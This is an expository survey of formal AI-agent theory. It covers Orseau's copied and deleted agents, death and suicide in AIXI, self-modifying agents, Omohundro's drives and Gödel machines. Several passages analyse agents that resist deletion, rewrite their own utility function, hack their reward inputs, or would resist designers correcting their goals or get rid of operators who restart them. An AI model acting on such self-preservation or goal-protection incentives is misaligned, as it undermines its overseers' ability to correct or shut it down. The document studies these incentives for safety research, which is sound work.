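The environment has access to all the slot numbers and actions but, unlike the 2011 environments, cannot read the programs. The agents don't know their slot numbers and can't observe the copying or one another's actions. Two copies that receive the same observation therefore remain identical, and neither can tell which one it is.

Orseau also requires that what happens to an agent depend only on its own history, its latest action and the slot numbers involved. This prevents copies from competing or cooperating, which rules out many interesting cases, but it avoids the open problem of how ideal agents can predict other ideal agents. The model is more general than the ordinary framework but less general than space-time embedding, because an unlimited outside computer still runs whatever is in the slots.

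### Whose rewards count

A reward-seeking agent needs a rule for which future rewards are its own. Orseau lists many possible rules, some of them odd. The agent could count the rewards that arrive in slot 1, in the slot it currently occupies, or in the slot numbered by the *t*-th prime. It could count the rewards received by its first copy, by all its copies, or by the copy with the lowest reward. It could also count the rewards of every agent that has ever output the actions 11011. All of these rules are valid extensions of the ordinary theory.

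Orseau develops three agents that represent two extreme views of identity. A "contentist" agent identifies itself with its information (its software and memory). A "locationist" agent identifies itself with its hardware. Like the 2011 agents, each comes in an informed and a learning version. In the formulas below, *μ* is the true environment, and each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before, where *γ* is below 1.

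The contentist is the copy-centred agent, which counts the rewards of all its copies:

$$V^{\text{cpy}}(h,a)=\sum_i P^i(h)\sum_j P^{ij}(ha)\sum_o \mu(c^{ij}o\mid h,a,i)\,\big[r(o)+\gamma V^{\text{cpy}}(hao)\big]$$

*c*<sup>*ij*</sup> means that the environment copies slot *i* to slot *j*, and *r*(*o*) is the reward in observation *o*. The first factor, *P*<sup>*i*</sup>(*h*), is the probability that the agent is in slot *i*, given its history. If three slots in a deterministic world hold agents with the same history, each has probability 1/3. The second factor, *P*<sup>*ij*</sup>, is the weight of the copy in slot *j*, which in a deterministic world is 1 divided by the number of copies.

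Orseau says that he chose equal weights arbitrarily, but some weighting is necessary. Without it, the agent would add up its copies' rewards. If the number of copies doubled at every step and *γ* were 0.9, each step would count 1.8 times as much as the one before, so the total would be infinite and the agent couldn't compare its options. Equal weights prevent this. They are equal among the copies made at each split, not across the final population. If an agent splits in two and one of the copies then splits into nine, the undivided copy has a weight of 1/2 and each of the nine has 1/18.

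In his talk, Orseau gave two readings of this formula. The agent may care equally about all its copies, or it may expect to become one of them without knowing which. The formula fits the second reading better, since we might expect an agent that cared about its copies to value having more happy ones, and this agent doesn't.

Orseau has two locationist agents. The static slot-centred agent counts only the rewards that arrive in one predefined slot *i*, and only while it has never left that slot:

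$$V^{\text{sta},i}(h,a)=\sum_o \mu(c^{ii}o\mid h,a,\text{always in } i)\,\big[r(o)+\gamma V^{\text{sta},i}(hao)\big]$$

He compares the slot to a bank account whose balance the agent wants to maximise, whatever happens to other accounts. If an informed agent of this kind can tell from its observations that it has left its slot, every action has value 0 for it, so it is indifferent to everything that follows.

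The dynamic slot-centred agent adapts to a move. It estimates which slot it occupies now and values the future of that slot:

$$V^{\text{dyn}}(h,a)=\sum_i P^i(h)\,V^{\text{dyn},i}(h,a)$$

$$V^{\text{dyn},i}(h,a)=\sum_o \mu(c^{ii}o\mid h,a,i)\,\big[r(o)+\gamma V^{\text{dyn},i}(hao,a')\big]$$

The action *a′* is the one the agent will take after the history *hao*, which may not be the best one for slot *i*. Suppose the agent knows that it is in slot 1, and the environment is about to copy it to slots 1 and 2 and give both copies the same observation. At the following step, action A will give a reward of 1 in slot 1 and 0 in slot 2, while action B will give 0.6 in slot 1 and 0.8 in slot 2. The present agent would like its successor in slot 1 to choose A. But the successor won't know which slot it is in, so it will value A at 0.5 and B at 0.7 and choose B. The present agent must therefore expect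 a reward of 0.6 from that step, not 1.

### Moving an agent

The teleporting paper defines its first experiment as a move, with only one agent at any time, although its abstract describes it as copying the agent into a second slot. If the agent takes action 0, it stays where it is and gets a reward *R′*. If it takes action 1, the environment cuts it out of its slot, pastes it into the next one and gives it a reward *R*. The agent faces the same choice at every step.

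The informed copy-centred agent moves whenever *R* is larger than *R′*. The agent in the new slot is its only copy and has the full weight of 1, so the agent loses nothing by moving. If the rewards are equal, Orseau's tie-breaking rule makes it stay.

Both informed slot-centred agents refuse for any *R*, however large, as long as *R′* is above 0. After a move, their slot is empty and yields nothing. (If *R′* is 0, staying yields nothing either, so they are indifferent.)

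AIXI was not designed for a world with slots, but it can still build up a history in one. A very simple ordinary environment, in which action 1 always gives *R* and action 0 always gives *R′*, fits everything AIXI could see in this experiment. Orseau proves that, for any margin, there is a history after which AIXI moves if *R* exceeds *R′* by more than that margin, and stays if *R′* exceeds *R* by more than that much. The slides make the stronger claim that AIXI moves exactly when *R* is larger. The proof shows only that such histories exist, not that AIXI will reach one by itself. Whether an AIXI that has never moved will try moving depends on its prior.

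### Copying an agent and deleting the original

In the second experiment, action 0 works as before. Action 1 makes the environment copy the agent into the next slot and leave the original in place. The copy gets *R* and the original gets 0. The environment deletes the original after it outputs one more action, which can be any action. After two steps, the situation is the same as after a move, with one agent in the new slot.

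For the copy-centred agent, the two experiments are very different. At every copying, it gives half its weight to an agent that gets nothing. If *V* is the value of always copying, then *V* = ½(*R* + *γV*) + ½ · 0, which gives *V* = *R*/(2 − *γ*). Never copying is worth *R′*/(1 − *γ*). The agent therefore copies only if

$$R > R'\,\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With *γ* = 0.9, the reward for copying must be more than 11 times the reward for staying, and with *γ* = 0.99 it must be more than 101 times. The table gives the values for *γ* = 0.9, *R* = 1 and *R′* = 0.1, assuming that the agent makes the same choice at every step and that AIXI has already learned the rewards.

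| Agent | Stay | Move | Copy, then delete the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred, informed | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Slot-centred, informed (static or dynamic) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AIXI | 1 | 10 | 10 |

So the copy-centred agent would move for ten times its usual reward, but would refuse to be copied for the same reward if its original then disappeared. The threshold is the same if the offer comes only once. Refusing is then worth 10*R′* and accepting is worth half of *R* + 9*R′*, so *R* must again exceed 11*R′*. The threshold is high because accepting also halves the value of the agent's later rewards.

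The required ratio is the same however long the doomed copy survives, provided that it gets no reward in that time. If it also received *R* before its deletion, the ratio would fall from 11 to 5.5. If the environment made nine good copies alongside the doomed one, the ratio would fall to about 2.1, because the doomed copy would have only a tenth of the weight. It seems odd that an agent should object less to one deletion merely because it has more surviving copies. This comes from the equal weights, which Orseau himself calls arbitrary.

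The difference between 1 and 11 also matters for real machines, where the receiving computer usually has a complete copy before the sending one erases its own. In the model, the transfer is worse for a copy-centred program if both copies are running, not merely stored. Orseau's slides avoid this in the cut-and-paste case by having one robot stop all its processes, send its memory to the other and erase itself. An operator could make a copy-centred program more likely to agree to a transfer by stopping the original before starting the copy.

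The paper has no experiment in which both copies survive, but its value functions determine what the agents would choose in one. Suppose the original keeps receiving *R′*, its copy receives *R*, and both get the same offer again at the next step. The copy-centred agent accepts the offer whenever *R* is larger than *R′*, because the average of the two is then larger than *R′*. The slot-centred agents are indifferent, since their slot yields *R′* either way.

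### What a copied agent can learn

AIXI's value of 10 for the second experiment is, in a sense, a mistake. Whenever the environment copies AIXI and then deletes the original, the surviving agent is the one that received *R*. After ten copyings, the environment has deleted ten agents, and the survivor remembers ten rewards and no deletions. Orseau calls this a kind of "anthropic effect". AIXI never expects to be the agent that the environment deletes, and more experience cannot correct this because deleted agents make no further observations.

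Learning versions of the copy-centred and slot-centred agents have no more information than AIXI, so Orseau expects them to behave like AIXI if they start with a prior over all computable environments. He therefore restricts their prior to environments that copy the agent and then delete one of the two copies, but leaves open how the environment numbers the slots. The learning copy-centred agent then behaves exactly like the informed version, because slot numbers don't affect its values.

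Orseau proves that if copying and staying give the same reward, and someone forces the learning static agent to follow a fixed computable rule for long enough, the agent will keep following that rule forever. For example, it will never copy itself if it has never done so before, and it will keep copying itself if it always has. The informed static agent would refuse to copy itself in both cases.

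The static agent behaves this way because it doesn't know which actions will keep it in its slot. It assigns value only to worlds in which it has always been in its own slot, and the prior allows some worlds in which the surviving copy is the one that stays there. Suppose that, of the worlds that still count, 90% by weight will keep the agent in its slot whatever it does, 9% will keep it there only if it sticks to its habit, and 1% will remove it if it sticks to its habit. Sticking to the habit then preserves its slot in 99% of the worlds, and breaking it preserves the slot in at most 91%. Further forced practice rules out more of the worlds in which the agent is removed for sticking to its habit, so the 1% shrinks towards zero. It can't rule out the worlds in which the agent is removed for breaking the habit, because the agent never breaks it. Orseau attributes this behaviour to habit and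 to "fear" of the unknown.

Orseau's talk applies the same problem to people. He asks whether you would agree to be duplicated in your sleep if the left copy would wake up in a blue room and get $100,000, while the right copy would be taken to a red room and painlessly killed. He then supposes that you have been forced to go through this for 1,000 nights without the reward and have woken up in the blue room every time, but that on the next night the left copy will go to the red room instead. The slides give no answer but note the similarity to the static agent. Having woken up safely 1,000 times is weak evidence that you will survive the next night, because each person who died in the red room also remembered waking up in the blue room every time before.

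Copying can also limit what any agent can know about its world. Orseau describes a "universal" environment that copies every agent at every step and shows 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. After ten steps there are 1,024 agents, one for each possible string of ten observations. He proves that, for any deterministic ordinary environment with these two observations, exactly one slot always contains an agent whose history fits that environment. One agent's history will therefore look like a long series of chess games, which would be extremely unlikely in a world of random coin tosses. No agent can rule out being in this environment, but the possibility doesn't affect its choices, because the same observations follow whatever it does.

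### Identity and the value function

Both papers cite the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* and borrow from the literature on personal identity the case of a machine that scans and disassembles a person in one place and reassembles the same body somewhere else. Orseau doesn't argue either way about whether the traveller survives. He thinks such questions about humans are unlikely to have a definite answer soon, and turns to software because the technology for teleporting it already exists.

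Orseau's method settles what each agent will do, but it is a doubtful test of identity. In the second experiment, the copy-centred agent refuses ten times its usual reward but accepts twelve times, and its identity can hardly depend on the size of the reward. The agents' choices also follow from value functions that Orseau wrote himself, as he acknowledges when he writes that "the agent's identity is defined by how it plans its future". The experiments can therefore show what follows from a given notion of identity, but not which notion is correct.

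Designers with a specific task have a simpler way to choose. *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues, 2023) considers agents that copy themselves to make a risky task more likely to succeed, such as data packets in an unreliable wireless network, where only one copy has to arrive. Its rule adds up the costs of all the copies but counts only the best copy's success. In one example, a stable option gives 10 on average with little variation, and a noisy one gives 5 on average with a standard deviation of 30. If two copies both choose the noisy option, the better result averages about 22, compared with 11 if both choose the stable one. Orseau's copy-centred agent averages over its copies, so it would choose the stable option for both. Under Wolfe and colleagues' rule, the agent would also accept the second experiment whenever *R* was larger than *R′*, provided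 the doomed copy had no cost.

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) reaches a related conclusion about agents that don't know which of several identical agents they are. He looks for the right decision directly, without calculating the probability of being one agent or another, and finds that it depends on whether the agents are selfish or altruistic towards each other. Orseau's second experiment is a clean example of this, because the informed copy-centred and slot-centred agents know the same facts, are both certain which slot they occupy, and disagree only about whose rewards matter.

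## How reward scale and the value function change the results

Whether Orseau's agents agreed to be copied depended on whose rewards they counted. Two papers from the 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence found a similar dependence in the ordinary agent-environment framework. In the first, an ideal agent protects its life or ends it depending on where zero falls on its reward scale. In the second, a self-modifying agent keeps or discards its goals depending on two details of the recursion it uses to plan.

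### Death as missing probability

AIXI bases its predictions on all the programs that fit its history, including some that will never output anything again because they have stopped or will run forever without a result. The universal prior has to include these programs because identifying them all in advance would require solving the halting problem (telling whether a given program ever finishes), which no algorithm can do. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. For example, if three programs remain, with relative weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third never outputs anything again, the probabilities add up to 0.8.

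In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing 0.2 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die at this step. The agent can't choose another action until the next observation arrives, so if none ever arrives, it never acts again. This interpretation can represent any sequence of death probabilities, because for each sequence some environment has exactly those shortfalls.

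A more familiar way to model death is as a trap, where the agent observes the same thing forever whatever it does. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent for an agent that maximises value if the trap's reward is 0. They take an environment with a shortfall, add a new observation with reward 0, give it the missing probability and make it repeat forever. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because value is a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities, and a reward of 0 adds nothing to that sum.

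So an agent with a shortfall behaves as if death were worth 0, although nobody has written that number anywhere in its design.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Designers can normally add the same constant to every reward without changing what an agent does, because every policy gains the same amount. This is no longer true if the agent can die, since it collects the constant only while it is alive. If *γ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the weight of step *t*, adding *c* to every reward changes the value of a policy to

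$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + c\cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\,\text{lived}}\gamma_t\Big]$$

The last factor is the policy's expected weighted lifetime, so a positive constant favours policies that keep the agent alive longer, and a negative one favours policies that shorten its life.

Suppose an agent can either die now or live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.4 at each, and all steps count equally. Living is worth 4 and dying is worth 0, so the agent chooses to live. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the same ten steps are worth −6, and the agent chooses to die because dying is still worth 0.

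Martin and colleagues prove that if no reward is negative and at least one action has a value other than 0, an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, they prove that it takes such an action whenever one is available. Death has value 0, which is the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best when they range from −1 to 0.

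Smaller shifts can also change an agent's behaviour. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2, but each use has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the first action is therefore worth 1, while always taking the second is worth 2/3. The formula above gives the values for other reward scales.

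| Added to every reward | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 |

The risky action pays exactly 1 more than the safe one in every row, but the agent prefers it only in the last two.

Ring and Orseau's Statement 6, which compares the reward-seeker with the survival agent, doesn't have this weakness. In their model, an overwritten agent still receives rewards as a simpleton, so subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the simpleton's rewards as well as other agents'. The reward scale would matter if overwriting the agent stopped its rewards.

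Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device. An agent whose rewards ran from −1 to 0 would have a reason to destroy itself, instead of improving itself further, once it was competent enough to do so. The designers would not have to rely on a prohibition that a clever agent might find a way around. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end its existence would be hard. The proposal also assumes that an agent becomes able to destroy itself at about the time it becomes dangerous. A mediocre agent might crash its own computer almost immediately, which would be safe but not useful. A capable one might find that its operators kept restarting it, which would give it a reason to get rid of them.

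### What a survivor believes

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate its risk of death from experience, but it can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues work out how this affects AIXI's beliefs.

They compare the true environment, which sometimes kills the agent, with a safe twin. They construct the twin by scaling up the probabilities of the possible observations at each step so that the probabilities add up to 1. The two environments give the same probabilities for what the agent will see if it survives, and differ only in the probability that it survives. If the true environment kills the agent with probability *L* at some step and the agent survives, the twin gave the observation that followed 1/(1 − *L*) times the probability that the true environment did. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the true environment by 1 − *L*, so these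 odds can never rise.

For example, suppose the risk of dying is 10% per step, and the agent considers only two environments, the dangerous one and its safe twin. It starts out believing that the dangerous one is eight times as likely. After surviving 20 steps, it considers them about equally likely. After 50 steps, it gives the dangerous one a probability of 4% and puts its chance of dying at the next step at 0.4%. This estimate keeps falling as the agent survives, while the real chance stays at 10%.

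Their final theorem shows that in a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its probability of death, given the actions it actually takes, tends to 0 whether or not the environment is safe. With a constant 10% risk of death at each step, only about one agent in 38,000 survives 100 steps, so hardly any get near that limit. The theorem is more relevant to environments where the danger is rare or fades over time. The odds, by contrast, start to fall as soon as the agent survives its first danger.

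AIXI can still believe that other actions would kill it. In an example from Martin and colleagues, an agent can either stay where it is, which is safe, or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never gets evidence against the hypothesis that jumping is fatal. It expects to live forever only because it doesn't intend to jump.

The selection effect that misled AIXI in Orseau's copying experiment also weakens the proposed safety device. If an agent with negative rewards survives a method of self-destruction that works half the time, its odds that the method sometimes works, rather than never, fall by half. After a few failures, the agent may give up on the method and return to earning the least bad reward it can.

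### Ignorance instead of death

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong arguments that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth writes that he doesn't think the death interpretation has been justified well enough. Programs that go silent are in the prior because no algorithm can remove them. One can therefore regard their silence as a defect in the predictor, which stops predicting even though the world carries on.

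On this view the missing probability represents ignorance. The agent has a set of probability distributions, which Wyeth and Hutter call a credal set, instead of a single one. Each distribution in the set divides the missing 0.2 among the possible futures in some way. To choose a policy using the whole set, the agent needs a rule, and Wyeth and Hutter examine one that assigns each policy its worst expected utility over the set. This value is a Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1. A third option, which goes back to Solomonoff, is to ignore the silent programs and rescale the probabilities of the rest, as in the construction of the safe twin.

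The three remaining programs from before show how these treatments differ. Suppose the first (weight 0.5) predicts a reward of 1, the second (weight 0.3) predicts 0.5, and the agent cares only about the next step.

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Every reward lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| Ignorance, worst case assumed | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| Silent programs ignored | 0.81 | −0.19 |

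Death and ignorance give the same result on the first scale, because the worst possible reward there is 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations agree for any finite set of non-negative rewards that includes 0. On the second scale the worst reward is −1, so under the ignorance interpretation the agent assumes −1 where the death interpretation would give it 0. The values in the last two rows fall by exactly 1, and the value in the first row falls by only 0.8.

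Adding a constant to every reward therefore doesn't change the choice of an agent that assumes the worst. In the ten-step example, this agent assumes the lowest reward for every step it can't predict. Before the shift, it values going on at 4 and the silent future at 0. After the shift, the values are −6 and −10, so it goes on in both cases.

The reward scale still matters, but designers now influence the agent's attitude to danger through the lowest reward on the scale instead of the position of zero. The only rewards in the perilous environment are 1 and 2, so the worst case after the interaction ends is a reward of 1 at every step. Always taking the risky action is then worth 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so the agent prefers it to the safe action, which is worth 1. If the designers add a reward of 0 to the scale, the value of the risky policy falls back to 2/3, even if the environment never gives that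 reward.

Wyeth and Hutter find that the worst-case rule has a technical advantage. For a broad class of non-negative utility functions, an algorithm can approach the resulting values from below, which isn't generally possible under the death interpretation if rewards can be negative. But they point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and that someone might still find a good argument for rescaling.

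Ignorance seems the better interpretation of AIXI's own shortfall, because the number of silent programs has no evident connection with physical dangers such as falling anvils. The death interpretation suits an environment designed so that the interaction really can end. The theorems about shifting rewards hold for an agent that knows it is in such an environment, but their implications for AIXI are less clear.

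### Three ways to value a rewrite

The second 2016 paper deals with self-modification rather than death. In Everitt and colleagues' model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of its policy or utility function for the next step. Only the agent can change its policy or utility function. The designers want it to do well by its original utility function *u*<sub>1</sub>.

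An agent that can change itself has to settle two questions when it plans. It can score a future step with the utility function it has now or with the one it will have then, and it can predict its later actions from its present policy or from the one it is about to install. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions that answer these questions differently. If *h′* is the history after the next observation, and each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before, the value of taking action *a* after history *h* is

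$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big]$$

Here *u*<sub>*t*</sub> and *π*<sub>*t*</sub> are the present utility function and policy, *u*<sub>*t*+1</sub> and *π*<sub>*t*+1</sub> are the ones the action installs, and each *V* continues the same recursion. The hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent evaluates every step with its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will always be in charge. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts which policy will act. Orseau and Ring's self-modifying agents are realistic, while the dualist planner that accepted the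 Simpleton Gambit too readily is ignorant.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess-playing agent that sends its moves as text. A bug in the interface lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always equals 1. Suppose good play earns the agent an average utility of 0.6 per step, arbitrary moves earn 0.1, and *γ* = 0.9. After the change, every move has the same utility under the new function, so the agent's moves become arbitrary.

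| Value function | Keep playing | Send the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing good chess after the command, so the command makes no difference to it. The realistic agent expects one more good move, worth 0.6, followed by arbitrary ones, worth 0.9 in total.

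Each row is an instance of a theorem. For the hedonistic agent, always choosing the constant utility function is optimal, because it gives the highest score that the recursion allows. For the ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in one rewrite have the same value, because the agent's predictions and scoring do not take the rewrite into account. The agent may therefore damage itself by accident.

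The third theorem is the most important. If the initial policy is optimal under the realistic value function, then every later policy the agent installs acts as well, judged by *u*<sub>1</sub>, as the original would have acted in its place. To prove this, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers installing a policy that would act worse than the original after some possible observation. The agent assigns every observation a probability above zero, and the rewrite changes nothing else. Installing the policy therefore has strictly lower expected value than keeping the original, so an agent that maximises value will not install it. The same argument then applies at the next step.

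This guarantee covers only the histories the agent reaches. A later policy may be bad in situations that can't arise, and the agent may make harmless changes, such as replacing its program with a faster one that behaves identically. Hibbard had already shown that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but that is also true of the ignorant agent, which is indifferent to self-modification. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe in the sense above.

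The guarantee doesn't cover the agent's inputs. If *u*<sub>1</sub> is the reward that the agent receives, a realistic agent will leave its utility function alone but may still hack the chess program to report a win, so the delusion box remains a problem.

It is less clear what the hedonistic agent does after its rewrite. Everitt and colleagues say that in the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its utility of 1, and that in milder cases it doesn't mind being shut down. They leave the exact conditions open, but the first paper's treatment of death is probably one of them. If death ends the sum, an agent with a constant utility of 1 maximises its weighted lifetime and is therefore a survival agent. If its utility still counts as 1 after a shutdown, it has no reason to avoid being shut down.

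### Omohundro's argument and its assumptions

Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that goal-seeking systems share certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. One is that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. He allowed for some exceptions that would want to change their utility functions.

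The theorem about realistic agents is a formal version of this argument, and the other two theorems identify agents to which it doesn't apply. Making the hedonistic agent more intelligent would not make the argument apply to it, because a more intelligent one would find the bug sooner. The argument would apply if we defined an agent's goal as whatever its choices maximise, since the hedonistic agent does preserve the goal of being satisfied in the future. But under that definition, the argument no longer tells designers what they need to know, which is whether the utility function they wrote will survive.

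The theorem also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility function don't depend on rewrites themselves, so the environment can't reward or punish the act of rewriting. The Simpleton Gambit violates this assumption, and a realistic agent would accept the gambit if the offer were genuine.

The assumption that the agent is perfectly rational turns out to be the most fragile. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent whose choices are worth up to *ε* less than the best ones. Without self-modification, such an agent can lose no more than *ε* from any point onwards. With it, the loss measured from step *t* can be as large as

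$$\min\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

This happens because the agent discounts the future. A loss of *δ* at step *t* counts as only *γ*<sup>*t*−1</sup>*δ* at the start, so a rewrite that ruins the agent late enough barely matters when it makes the choice. With *γ* = 0.9, the most it can lose is 10. If *ε* is 0.01, a thousandth of that, the agent can lose everything from about step 67 onwards. With *γ* = 0.99 and an error of the same relative size, that point comes at about step 690. The step in the proof that rules out bad policies fails for the same reason. If a policy goes wrong after only one observation in a million and then loses the full 10, its expected loss is 0.00001, far below *ε*.

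These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every slightly imperfect agent would decay like this. They also don't think that knowing about its own imperfection would necessarily help the agent, because the same error would affect its reasoning about the imperfection.

Mistakes in the agent's knowledge are less serious if it still optimises perfectly. If its utility function is off by at most *ε* at every step, the loss is at most 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*), or 0.2 out of 10 with *ε* = 0.01 and *γ* = 0.9. If its beliefs about the next observation are off by at most 0.01, the bound is about 1.65. Neither loss grows over time, because exact optimisation preserves the agent's goals: it never installs a policy that looks worse according to its nearly correct knowledge.

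These bounds apply to a model that is slightly wrong everywhere, but an agent can also be badly wrong about one thing, such as which of its actions alter its own program. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows this, and they say that learning it from experience is an important next step. An agent that mistakes the fatal command in the chess interface for an ordinary move would be in the same position as the ignorant agent, even if it planned with the realistic value function.

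Even when all the assumptions hold, designers may not like what the agent preserves. Suppose they make it try a random action in 5% of steps to keep it learning, and it expects 0.6 from its best action and 0.2 from a random one. The random actions lose it 0.02 per step on average, so a realistic agent would rewrite itself to stop exploring. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent whose utility function is meant to change as it learns about human values would likewise want to become one that no longer learns. They also expect a realistic agent to resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function, but their theorem doesn't establish this, because only the agent can modify itself in their model.

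## Gödel machines: rewriting one's own code only after a proof

An agent that optimises almost perfectly can still approve a rewrite that later ruins it. A stricter rule lets an agent rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that follows this rule, years before Orseau and Ring's papers. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for proofs.

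### Solver and searcher

The machine is a program on an ordinary computer. Schmidhuber calls the contents of the computer's storage at cycle *t* the state *s*(*t*), and the situation outside it *Env*(*t*). In each cycle the hardware performs one elementary operation, which a fixed function *F* describes:

$$s(t)=F\big(s(t-1),\,Env(t-1)\big)$$

A Gödel machine's state includes a clock, the inputs *x*, the outputs *y* and the software *p*. The hardware advances the clock. The inputs change only after a program requests new input, and the outputs can affect the outside world. At the start, *p* consists of two programs that share the computer's time. The solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning program, even a poor one. The searcher looks for a rewrite of *p* that it can prove useful.

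The designers decide what counts as useful by choosing a utility function. The typical one is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at cycle *T*:

$$u(s,Env)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s,Env\Big]$$

This utility already accounts for the time the machine spends computing, which AIXI ignores, because the machine could have used that time to earn reward. It also favours a longer life if the machine's actions affect how long it lives.

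### Six kinds of axiom

The searcher reasons from axioms that the designers write into *p*. Schmidhuber describes six kinds.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the storage changes from one cycle to the next | The pointer to the current instruction goes up by one unless a certain bit signals a jump |
| Reward | The cost of operations and the value of inputs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits read 11 |
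| Environment | How inputs may depend on earlier outputs | The environment is some unknown but deterministic program |
| Uncertainty | The rules of arithmetic, probability and statistics | Given certain bits now, a particular input will probably arrive within 15,597 cycles (a theorem that such rules help to prove) |
| Initial state | What the storage contained at the start | Bits 7 to 9 read 010 |
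| Utility | The machine's goal | Maximise expected total reward up to cycle *T* |

These axioms describe the program that contains them. Schmidhuber points out that this self-reference poses no real difficulty, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

### From proof to switch

The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques. Each one writes a candidate rewrite, *switchprog*, and tries to prove that running it would help. It can extend the proof only with axioms, consequences of earlier lines, and records of what the storage contained at a certain time, so it can't insert an invalid step. The records are useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

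A proof technique succeeds when it reaches a target theorem:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\big]\;>\;u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\textit{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

The symbol ⊕ means "with this one bit set as shown". If *switchbit* is 1 at time *t*<sub>1</sub>, the machine runs the rewrite. If it is 0, the old software carries on, and its searcher goes on looking for other rewrites. An instruction called *check* then makes the switch in four steps:

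1. It tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem.
2. It tests whether enough time remains before *t*<sub>1</sub>. The theorem has to concern a future moment because checking and switching also take time.
3. It sets *switchbit* to 1 and waits until *t*<sub>1</sub> has passed.
4. It hands control to *switchprog*, which can overwrite everything except the parts of storage that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

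No other instruction can set the bit or start the rewrite.

### What the theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem shows that, for any utility function the axioms can express, and assuming the axioms are consistent, starting a rewrite that has passed the check has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. So although the target theorem compares only two options, the machine does not adopt the first small improvement and thereby miss a larger one.

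In the proof, the machine can either run the present rewrite or continue with its old software. Continuing includes every rewrite the old searcher would find later, and everything those rewrites would lead to. If waiting for one of them were better, the target theorem would be false, and the searcher couldn't have proved it.

Suppose a machine earns 1 unit of reward per cycle. It has found rewrite A, which would raise this to 2 but delete the searcher. After another 100 cycles, the searcher would find rewrite B, which raises the reward to 3. If the machine has 1,000 cycles left, A yields 2,000 units and waiting for B yields 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800, so the target theorem for A is false. If it has only 150 cycles left, A yields 300 and waiting yields 250, so the theorem is true and the machine can delete its searcher. For a version of A that kept the searcher, the theorem would be true in both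 cases, because the machine could still switch to B.

"Globally optimal" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. If a rewrite C would earn 10 units per cycle but the old searcher would need longer than the machine's lifetime to find it, C doesn't count, and a worse rewrite A can still be globally optimal. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove to be one, however large. If it never finds such a proof, it runs its original solver for life, which is consistent with the theorem.

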